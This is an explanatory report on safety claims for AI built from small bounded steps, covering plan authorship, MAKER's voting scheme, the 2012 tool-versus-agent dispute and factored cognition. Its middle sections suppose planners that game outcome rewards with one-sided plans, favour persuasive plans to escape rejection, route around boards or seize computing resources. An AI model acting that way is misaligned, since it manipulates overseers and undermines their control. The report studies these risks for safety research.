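# Human-written and model-written plans in AI systems built from small, bounded steps

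## What a plan is, who can write it, and why authorship matters for safety

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can take on a long task in two broad ways. In an autonomous agent, the model chooses and carries out its own steps in a loop until it judges the task done. In a bounded design, the model does only short pieces of work, each invoked separately, and does not pursue a goal on its own between them. A person, or an ordinary program that a person wrote, assigns the pieces and collects the results. The hope that an AI limited to small tasks would be safer than one pursuing a larger goal predates today's models and led to a dispute in 2012 over whether to build AI as a tool or as an agent.

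A plan (or decomposition) is the list of steps that a long task is divided into, with their order and dependencies. The executor is the model call that carries out a step. A plan is human-written if a person chose its steps and model-written if a model chose them. A model-written plan stays model-written even if a person later edits or approves it. An approver is a person who accepts, rejects or edits steps that a model proposed.

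These definitions are deliberately strict. Much human oversight consists of a person approving a list that a model wrote, and it is not obvious that approving a list gives the same protection as writing it.

### One market report, four arrangements

Suppose a firm that makes espresso machines is thinking of selling them in Poland, and a manager needs a report on the market.

She might write the steps herself: list the brands on sale, collect their prices from retailers, find the import statistics, estimate the market size, read a sample of customer reviews, draft the report, and check every number against its source. For each step, she makes a new model call, includes only the material needed for that step, and reads the output.

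The model can also draft the plan for her to edit. She types her request and gets nine steps back. She deletes two, moves one forward and adds a step on repair costs, because she knows buyers ask about them. The executor calls then run as before.

The model can also draft the plan for her to approve. She reads the nine steps, sees nothing wrong and accepts them. They may be the steps she would have written, or they may include one that she would never have thought of and whose purpose she has to guess.

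Finally, the model may plan and act alone. The user sends a request, and the model chooses the steps, changes them when a website blocks it, decides when to stop, and returns a finished report.

The last arrangement is an autonomous agent. The other three are bounded designs, as long as the executor calls stay short and separate. Editing a plan is not sharply distinct from approving it, since an editor who changes one word has mostly approved the plan, and the same person may do both within an hour.

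A plan can also serve one task or many. The manager might write her seven steps for this report only, or the firm might write them once for every country it considers and have a program run the calls in that order each time. The standing plan spreads its author's effort over hundreds of reports, and the firm can test and repair it. But it fits each report less closely. If one Polish retailer happens to publish its sales figures, a program following the standing plan won't use them. This complicates any comparison of human and model planners. A model that writes a new plan for each task may beat a standing human plan because its plan was written for that task, not because the model plans better than a person would have with the same task in view.

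### Why splitting a task can help

One reason is that agents often had less trouble with single steps than with stringing many together, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose that every step must be correct, and that each is correct independently with probability *p*. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time. Over a million steps, the chance of success is effectively zero at either rate. A 90% chance of completing a million steps without error would require an error rate of about one in ten million per step.

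Splitting a task into separate calls lets a person or a program check each step and catch an error before the next step builds on it. It also lets each call work from a short context, which helps because models become less reliable as their context fills up. Splitting does not by itself raise the chance that every step succeeds, since any of the calls can still fail.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, pushed this to an extreme with a system named MAKER. For each step, MAKER samples answers from several separate calls and accepts an answer once it leads every rival by *k* votes. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (a pessimistic assumption), the right answer wins with probability

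$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* at 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million, and a lead of four to about one in a hundred million. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks remain practical. The steps do have to be small, because two samples will rarely agree on every step if one call covers many. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

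Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work by others, models that wrote out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six disks. MAKER gave every move to separate calls of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, required the winning answer to lead by three votes, and threw away any answer that ran too long or broke the format. It finished without an error. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason, which is a concern because voting works only while separate calls do not keep making the same mistake.

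People supplied the split in this experiment; the model did not find it. Every prompt contained the same rule: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The researchers also decided that a step would be one move, and they describe the automatic discovery of good splits as an open question. So MAKER is strong evidence that a model can follow a good plan for a very long time, and hardly any evidence about who can write one. (Models asked for a strategy do most often suggest this same rule, the paper reports, but it is a well-known rule for a well-known puzzle.)

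An experiment in an appendix goes a little further. Model calls proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This result is promising but small, and schoolbooks have explained how to split a multiplication for centuries. Voting on plans for a market report is harder because two good plans may have few steps in common. Meyerson and colleagues expect that votes on strategy will need a looser test than an exact match.

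The compounding arithmetic can also understate what autonomous agents can do, because it assumes that every error is fatal, whereas an agent may notice its error and go back. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in what agents can finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. A constant risk of failure per step would not produce that plateau.

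METR measures what agents can do by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Its newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026). According to a second-hand account, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure needs some discounting because models did markedly worse on judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's agents, working unaided, succeed on only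 35% of real internal research tasks of four to eight hours.

For bounded designs, what METR counts as a task matters as much as the time horizon it reports. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that can be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done many times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Nobody can write out the steps of such a job in advance, so a person who writes the plan has to extend it after every result. This is tedious enough to make it very tempting to let the model write the plan instead.

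### The safety case, taken apart

It is more useful to treat the safety of bounded designs as four claims than as the single property people often describe, because any of the four could fail while the others hold. This division is a tool for comparing the cases and does not come from the literature.

- The authorship claim: a human chose each step, so no step serves an aim that the human did not set.
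- The checking claim: each call is small enough for someone to check.
- The stopping claim: nothing runs on between calls, so the human can stop at every boundary.
- The training claim: developers did not reward the model for distant outcomes, so it has not learned to steer towards them.

The authorship claim is the one that most obviously depends on who writes the plan. The manager's seven steps do not include posing as a distributor to obtain a rival's wholesale prices, so no call is assigned to do that. But this protection depends on how much the steps specify. "Collect the prices" leaves open how to collect them, and a human-written plan with the single step "write the report" gives no protection. The claim also applies less directly to standing plans. In MAKER, people chose a rule rather than each of a million moves, and they could vouch for the moves only because the rule was so simple.

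The difficulty of checking steps depends on their size and number. A person can verify one move of the Hanoi puzzle in a few seconds, but no one is going to verify a million of them. MAKER relied instead on agreement between calls of the same model. Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps also improve safety. They say that a call with a narrow assignment has little information and can affect little, which makes it easier to confine and audit, and that several calls working separately on each step have less opportunity to collude. This argument depends on the size of the steps, and at first sight it holds whoever wrote the plan.

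If a model writes the plan, the system needs one exception to its small, bounded steps, because some call has to look at the whole task. That call is the least confined in the system, and its output is the hardest to check because a reader has to work out what the steps do in combination. A reader can find each of nine steps harmless and still miss that the plan draws all its customer reviews from the one shop with the happiest customers.

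The stopping claim depends on the software around the model. In a bounded design, work halts unless someone starts the next call, whereas an agent continues unless someone interrupts it. This difference depends on who starts the next call, not on who wrote the plan. If a program starts each call automatically, as in MAKER, the steps are still bounded, but no human decides between them whether to continue.

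The training claim concerns the model's history. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and reward it for good results. An outcome-trained planner is a model whose reward depends on how a whole task turned out, not on a judgement of each step. If a developer rewarded such a planner whenever readers of its reports went on to invest, plans that led to cheerful reports would earn more reward. Training would then favour those plans, perhaps through the same one-sided choice of reviews. This could happen without anyone intending it, and no single step would look wrong. Training that rewarded only steps that a person judged sensible in themselves would not create this pressure.

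An approver cannot tell from a list of steps how a model was trained. It is not safe to assume the training was harmless, since Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. Someone who writes her own plan and gives the steps to a model trained this way can still claim human authorship, but she loses at least part of the claim about training. This probably matters less for an executor than for a planner, because a small step leaves little room to steer, but this is a guess, and the arrangement does not guarantee it.

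### What approval changes

Two existing frameworks help show what changes when the human approves steps instead of writing them. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, adopted the same four as its working description of an agentic system.

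Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built or trained for a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions over a long horizon. Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user has to type the queries, pick the papers and take the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

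The match with the four claims is rough but informative. A plan is an instruction on how to reach the goal, so a human-written plan keeps underspecification low and leaves the long-term planning to the person, which restates the authorship claim. Checking and stopping both put a human between the model and the world, which lowers directness of impact. The training claim is about goal-directedness.

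When the model drafts the plan and the human approves it, directness of impact stays low because nothing happens without her consent. Underspecification and long-term planning both go up, since the system now gets a goal and works out the steps. Goal-directedness depends on how the developers trained the planner, not on her consent. Approval alone therefore keeps only one of the four marks low. Each executor call is still as narrow as before, but the planning call adds agency. Editing works somewhat better than approval, to the extent that the editor adds steps of her own.

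*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies systems by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and traces such scales back to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same throughout. As an operator, the user does the planning. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan directly. As a consultant, she asks for changes and the agent regenerates the plan. As an approver, she sees the plan but is not asked for feedback on it, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs a password or her consent to a consequential action. As an observer, she can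 watch the agent and switch it off.

Their approver thus has less say than the manager who accepts nine steps before any of them runs. The manager falls between their consultant and their approver, because the plan needs her consent but she contributes nothing to it. This report uses "approver" more broadly, for anyone who accepts, rejects or edits proposed steps. When reading any study of approval, it helps to check whether people were judging a plan or one action at a time.

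Feng and colleagues raise two open questions about approval: whether users who have lost interest will approve actions carelessly, and whether a misaligned agent (one whose objective conflicts with the user's) might exploit that to get risky actions through. They add that an agent that needs permission can look safer than one that doesn't, even though the risks are similar if the only difference is a simple approval. How much protection approval gives is partly an empirical question, and records from coding assistants in daily use show how often people approve.

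Who writes the plan would matter little if human-written plans worked as well as model-written ones. Parity means that a bounded design does as well on a task as an autonomous agent built on a comparable model. If a bounded design can reach parity when following a human-written plan, its users can keep the authorship claim without losing performance. If it reaches parity only when the model drafts the plan, they have to give up either some performance or that claim. For any bounded design, we therefore need to find out whether parity requires a model-written plan and, if it does, which of the four safety claims still hold when the human only approves the plan.

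## The 2012 dispute over an AI that only displays its plan

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was working towards "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals would stay good for people however capable it became. One of Karnofsky's reasons was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool.

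Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program compares several routes, scoring each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one on a map. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program gains nothing if she takes its advice, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick her.

A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed data set. The agent then carries out that action. The tool shows it to the user in a form she can understand, together with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well, and she decides what to do. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate calculating from acting in practically all existing software. He thought a machine with superhuman general intelligence could work the same way, and that people should expect it to.

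Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had already argued by email over a sketch of such a program. (Jaan Tallinn is a programmer who supported the institute.) Write *f*(*a*, *D*) for the predicted outcome of an action *a*, and *U* for how well an outcome fits what the user asked for. The sketch then amounts to

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;U\big(f(a,D)\big)$$

A tool ends by reporting *a*\*, and an agent ends by executing it.

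In this bounded design, a model writes the plan and a human approves it, so its safety has to rest on checking, stopping and the program's lack of any drive, rather than on a human having written the plan. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. He also expected humans to do less of the work over time. If the tool needed more data, it would at first only suggest how to collect it, and its owners could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had clearly worked.

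### Who decides which plan is best

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). In part of his answer, he defended the institute's usefulness by arguing that a planner and an agent would need the same specialists. He expected the two to be much alike inside, since both need a predictive model of the world and some way of locating the user in it. His argument about the search is more relevant here.

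Karnofsky's sketch loops over every possible action, which no real planner does. Yudkowsky would build a route planner on A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. A faster variant, weighted A*, guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. The suggested route therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal. He also cites the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20. He concludes that the answer to an open-ended problem reflects both the goal and which solutions the search can easily generate.

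This hardly matters on a drive to the airport. If the best route takes an hour, a route within 10% of it adds at most six minutes, and the program's definition of "best" matches the driver's.

Suppose the board of the espresso-machine firm asks a tool AI for the restructuring plan that would maximise profit over five years. Very different plans may score almost the same, and which one the tool returns will depend on criteria that nobody chose. One of these plans closes the repair workshops, because customers with broken machines then buy new ones. The customers' anger peaks in the sixth year, after the period the board specified. The board did define "best" in its request, but only as five-year profit, which was a small part of what it cared about.

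The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned that a powerful search may return a solution its users never intended, and that a sufficiently sophisticated search may start to plan its own work, making the program resemble an agent. As an example of an unintended solution, he described an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit used its own board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. That search was neither general nor intelligent, so the risk of unintended solutions does not depend on superintelligence.

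### What the user can check

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can simply "report" the result of a large search. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation is based on a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might propose a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and the user would have to take on faith that the protein folds as predicted.

A readable display omits nearly everything about a plan, so some part of the program has to choose what to include. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky imagines two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The display will mention the collection only if the program has some representation of music as valuable. Listing every consequence would not solve this, because the list would never end.

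In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) concluded that the ability to summarise is nearly the whole problem. He pointed out that users cannot pick a good summariser by the display-and-choose method, because they would need to know the plan to judge its summary. They could train the program on toy problems with known answers and spot-check it on real ones, which he considered better than nothing but a weak security measure.

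Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that this difficulty had come up many times in ordinary software. He could not understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map showed him what he needed. Yudkowsky countered with the system that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It combined 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways to see why it made the recommendations it did, but neither he nor Yudkowsky investigated.

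Karnofsky's argument is stronger for any subject where people already know what to look at. A driver can compare the line on the map with streets she knows. The espresso firm's board has partial equivalents, such as a budget and a cash-flow forecast. These will show the money saved by closing the workshops, but they will show the angry customers only if someone included a line for them.

Commenters also objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, when many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form that people could read and debug. Language models now write plans in ordinary sentences, so the board can read every step, but the text does not reliably show why the model chose those steps over others.

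Yudkowsky thinks that requiring the user to understand the plan, as part of the program's goal, would create new problems. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that she is certain to die soon. In despair she ends her life, which makes the forecast accurate and rids her of the disease at no cost. If the program scored the result instead of the accuracy of her beliefs, it could give her a false forecast that led her to act in a way it scored highly.

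Whether any of this can happen depends on what the planner predicts. In the formula above, *f* predicts what follows if someone carries out the action. Another planner might use a function *g* that predicts what follows if the user sees the plan:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;U\big(g(a,D)\big)$$

This second planner favours persuasive plans, since a plan that the user rejects achieves nothing. Armstrong's argument about lethal plans applies here. A plan to kill one named person after another would score badly, because people would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop following it. The planner would instead favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

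Commenters answered that Karnofsky's tool is of the first kind and only reports which plans score highest. One noted that predicting the reader's reaction could even help, because it would eliminate openly monstrous plans. I think the distinction is sound if programmers write the scoring and the display separately, as Karnofsky imagined. It is much less reassuring for a planner trained on outcomes, which can come to favour persuasive plans even though nobody wrote a function like *g*.

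### Replacing "display" with "execute"

A commenter objected to Karnofsky's proposal using its main premise, that programmers can separate calculating a plan from displaying or executing it. If so, the commenter argued, replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" converts the tool into an agent, and the reverse edit converts an agent into a tool.

Tallinn had put a version of this to Karnofsky in 2011. He described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the planner which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, then sends it. Karnofsky conceded that such an extension was probably easy, but noted that the program might accomplish less than a well-funded human. He worried more about a person using the planner to seize power. He wrote that Google Maps would not drive anyone's car unless someone connected it to the car. He considered that neither easy nor tempting,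 though companies have since pursued self-driving cars.

The swap shows that the protection lies in how people use the planner, and that they can remove it without making the planner any more capable. It does not show that displaying a plan is dangerous. People also have reasons to remove the protection. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said that once a program answers a question reliably, he routinely lets it act with as little human input as possible. He added that he had learned to do so safely only through long experience and many errors. Yudkowsky observed that most software acts without human approval, whether it is allocating a computer's memory or adjusting a car's fuel mix, because getting human advice takes too much effort or adds too little. Tallinn expected competing groups to cut the time their planners spent waiting for a person.

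In the route example, the swap produces a self-driving car, and the main new risk is a crash. In the restructuring example, it produces a program that cancels leases and sends dismissal letters, and the firm loses the week in which its finance director might have asked why the workshops had to close.

### When the danger is in the plan

Under the swap argument, the displayed plan looks harmless until someone changes the last instruction. Yudkowsky took a stronger position in conversations about very capable systems with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. MIRI published the conversations in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, both men accept, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI is coming, perhaps suddenly, and that it could destroy the world.

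Yudkowsky thinks the plan itself is dangerous. A plan that reliably achieves something difficult has to foresee obstacles, including people who might object, and provide a way around each of them. It has the same effect whether a machine or a person carries it out, and a person who approves it without fully understanding it becomes a means of carrying it out. A commenter had similarly warned Karnofsky in 2012 that people who followed a large, clever plan without understanding it could take over the world unknowingly.

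The restructuring plan can show this on a small scale. If it requires 200 dismissals, the employees' council might block them if the firm announced them together. A planner that predicts this reaction may propose ten rounds of twenty instead. It can do so without deceiving the board, which can read about all ten rounds. But the board's approval does not protect the employees, and the board may not recognise a step that works around the board itself. This problem does not arise in planning a route to the airport, because the roads do not react to the driver's intentions.

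Displaying a plan also cannot prevent harm that occurs while the system searches for it. Tallinn worried that a powerful system might seize computing resources to calculate its answer. Karnofsky replied that people constantly estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and that a prediction function could be an ordinary calculation on fixed data. This is a good reply for the program he sketched, but a weaker one for a planner that can run experiments or use the internet while it plans.

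Ngo doubted that useful planners had to be so dangerous. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he notes that AI systems had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected. He thought that AIs would probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, who later proposed the open agency model, raised the related objection that studies of superintelligence typically assume a single rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers.

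The disagreement is about how much search a useful plan needs. Planning a drive or a modest restructuring does not require an unbounded search, and a planner that adapts a few familiar reorganisations will rarely find an ingenious way to get around its own board. But Yudkowsky was thinking of plans that achieve what people cannot, and showing that modest tasks can be planned safely with limited search does not address those plans.

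### How much approval can catch

In the comments, Karnofsky proposed that people run the program, inspect its plan, question it about the plan's effects, and adjust the program if the plan looks destructive. They would then carry out an acceptable plan by other means and repeat the process until they trusted the program. A flawed plan does little harm if no one carries it out, and he argued that such experiments would teach developers more than a theory of safety worked out in advance.

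Comparing alternative plans also helps. If a second plan keeps the workshops open and earns 2% less, the board learns that the first plan's advantage depends on closing them, and can ask why. The comparison helps only if the plans differ in relevant ways. Armstrong expected a badly specified request to produce a long list of variants of the same terrible idea, though he conceded that even this list would help the owners correct the program.

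Repeated rejection, however, selects for plans that look good, which may not be sound. Suppose the board accepts 95% of sound plans and 5% of unsound ones. If half of the planner's proposals are sound, 95% of the plans the board accepts will be sound. If only one proposal in a hundred is sound, that share falls to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases explains why the two sides could disagree about the same procedure. Karnofsky pictured a planner that is usually right and sometimes misunderstands, whereas Yudkowsky pictured a vast space of plans in which acceptable ones are rare.

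Bostrom pointed out that approval works even with an untrustworthy planner when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, as with many mathematical problems. A restructuring plan is hard to verify, since the only conclusive test is to restructure the company. Bostrom divided advanced AIs into oracles, which answer questions, genies, which carry out commands, and sovereigns, which pursue open-ended aims, and he treated tools as a further possibility. Yudkowsky remarked that he viewed oracles much less favourably than Bostrom did.

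### Which safety claims are at stake

The claim that people can check the plan starts to weaken well before the planner reaches superhuman ability. Yudkowsky's points about search and summaries already apply to a planner as good as a competent management consultant, as the repair workshops show, although at that level a board can still ask questions and hire a second consultant. When the planner is far beyond human ability, checking works only for plans that are easy to verify.

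The stopping claim is more robust in this respect: as long as the program only displays its plan, the user can decline to act, however capable the planner is. But the swap can remove this protection at any level of capability, since it requires only that people find the planner useful and the delay annoying. In Yudkowsky's later argument, the user can still stop but is unlikely to see a reason to. This part of the argument applies mainly to superhuman planners, since a mediocre planner's attempts to manipulate its readers would probably be clumsy enough to notice.

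Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no drive to deceive corresponds to the training claim. Whether it holds depends less on how capable the planner is than on how developers built it. Rewarding a model for outcomes makes the claim less likely to hold, even when the model is quite weak.

Neither side defended the authorship claim. A human-written plan would avoid most of Yudkowsky's objections, since no machine search would choose the steps, but it would also limit the plan to what a person can think of. In his Rubik's Cube example, unaided human planning does not produce a 20-move solution. He did not deny that having a person accept a machine-written plan might add some safety. He wrote that he had thought at length about what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" but had made little progress in stating it precisely. Researchers have since begun to measure part of this gain by giving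 people flawed plans and counting how often they notice the flaws.

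## Splitting questions into small parts: from human-written to learned decompositions

Factored cognition, a later research programme, began with people writing the plan, which neither side of the 2012 dispute had proposed. Ought (2018), a research organisation that did much of the work, wanted to divide the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that need almost no context, so that people who don't know the whole problem can supervise each piece.

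The researchers hoped that machines would eventually take over more of this work, including splitting the questions. The main proposal for a model that learns to split questions is older than most of the experiments with hand-written splits. The account below is therefore ordered by how much of the plan humans wrote, from most to least, rather than by date.

### A fixed rule for summarising books

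The simplest human-written plan is a rule that people write once. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used such a rule to summarize whole novels with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and the novels in its training set averaged over 100,000 words.

If a text is short enough, the model summarises it. If not, a program cuts it into pieces, collects a summary of each, joins the summaries and has the model summarise the result. An average book yielded about 200 passages. Each summary at the next level combined the summaries of ten to thirteen neighbouring passages, and most books took three rounds of summarising summaries. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level in each call, because a passage from late in a novel makes little sense alone.

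People wrote sample summaries and then compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kind people preferred. People judged each summary only against the text the model was given for that step, so a passage summary received no reward for improving the summary of the book. The authorship claim and most of the training claim therefore still hold for this system, even though its developers used reinforcement learning.

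Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, summarised it, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were clearly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors at one step carried over into the next.

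The splitting rule caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Detective novels raise a similar problem when the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end. Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of splitting might fix some of these cases, though it probably wouldn't help when resentment builds slowly through signs that are each too small for a chapter summary. The plan placed the cuts between passages at random, and the researchers found that moving the cuts changed the summaries considerably.

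### People splitting questions for one another

Ought tested the idea on people before relying on models. It built Mosaic, a web app in which participants answered a question by posing subquestions to others, and Relay, which imposed no such structure and let the researchers see what strategies people came up with. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a relay experiment in which participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles, but the experiment taught little about factored cognition. A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* who had watched the participants wrote that the groups found the problems hard, possibly because of the problems themselves, the teams or the software.

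Ought (2020) got clearer results from a narrower task. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations, while a second expert picked quotations that counted against the subclaims. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the purpose was to learn whether schemes such as amplification, described below, could work at all.

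Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, about four steps per claim, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data and the judges disagreed widely. Under another cut-off, the procedure accepted nine false claims. One of them shows how steps that are acceptable one by one can still support a wrong conclusion. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. The subclaims seemed to support it, and the judges missed that the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

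### Revising a split by hand

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) split questions into steps by hand and had models carry out the steps. They worked at Ought on Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. They started with a simple split in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. They tested this on papers for which they already knew the answers, and used a viewer that shows the input and output of every call to find the one that had failed. Then they rewrote that part, by dividing it further or by adding context or examples, and ran the test again.

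| Question about the paper | Answers tested | Simple split | Revised split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments did it report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Mixed questions on language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

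These gains are large, but the tests were small. They compare one human-written split with a better one, so they don't show whether either performs as well as an autonomous agent. Some of the improvement came from better examples in the prompts rather than from new steps.

The placebo result suggests that a good plan need not resemble human reasoning. Half of the revised split copied the way the researchers read a paper, which is to list the treatment groups, describe each one, and ask whether any of them received a placebo. The other half applied the placebo question to each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Almost all of the gain came from this second half. Whenever the first half found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, and so returned "unclear". Reppert and colleagues discovered this only because they had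 the correct answers and could inspect the steps of the run. They also tried a crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", which scored 94% on the yes-or-no question but only 10% on describing the placebo.

The last row of the table is more encouraging for standing plans. The researchers developed that split on medical trials, and it worked on papers from another field with new examples but no redesign. But they say their splits helped mostly by getting the model to use long texts better. Newer models can read a whole paper in one call, so the table only shows how splitting affected a model from 2022.

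### Iterated amplification

Nobody can revise a split by hand for every new question. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a model learn to split questions by watching a person do it. They had in mind questions too large for anyone to answer or even judge directly, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A person can instead ask how useful each design is, what it costs and what might go wrong, and can split each of those questions again.

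The method involves a person *H*, a main model *X* that answers questions, and a second model *H*′ that learns to stand in for the person.

1. *H* receives a question *Q* and writes a subquestion *Q*₁ that would help with it.
2. *X* supplies an answer *A*₁. *H* reads it and writes the next subquestion, and they continue for *k* rounds.
3. *H* combines the subanswers into a final answer *A*, and a program stores the whole exchange.
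4. *H*′ learns from the stored exchanges to predict which subquestions *H* writes and how *H* combines the subanswers.
5. *H*′ takes the person's place and works through many more questions with *X* in the same way.
6. *X* learns to produce the resulting answers directly, in a single call.

These processes run at the same time. At the start *X* answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that are easy enough to do without help. Once *X* has learned to answer those, the person and *X* together can answer slightly harder ones, which *X* then learns. *X* is therefore always learning from aslightly better system, made up of the person and *X* working together.

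One of the five test tasks used a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges 64 items. The question was where an item *x* ends up after many applications of the rule, and the split halves the problem:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

To find where *x* is after twelve applications, *H* asks where *x* is after six, then where the item in that position goes after six more. *X* therefore only needs to be good at questions half as large as the current one.

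*X* learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. *H* made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions about how to split questions, depending on the task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. *H*′ must have made far more of these decisions than *H*, because *X* needed roughly as much training as the other model and the researchers reused each answer only about ten times.

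A hand-coded program played *H* in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn such messy splits.

If the method did work with people, a person would write thousands of splits and a model would write nearly all the rest. The model's splits count as model-written plans under the definitions used here, and the authorship claim fails for them because no person chose the particular subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expected people to delegate more once *X* was very capable, when they might even leave the search for a useful subquestion to it.

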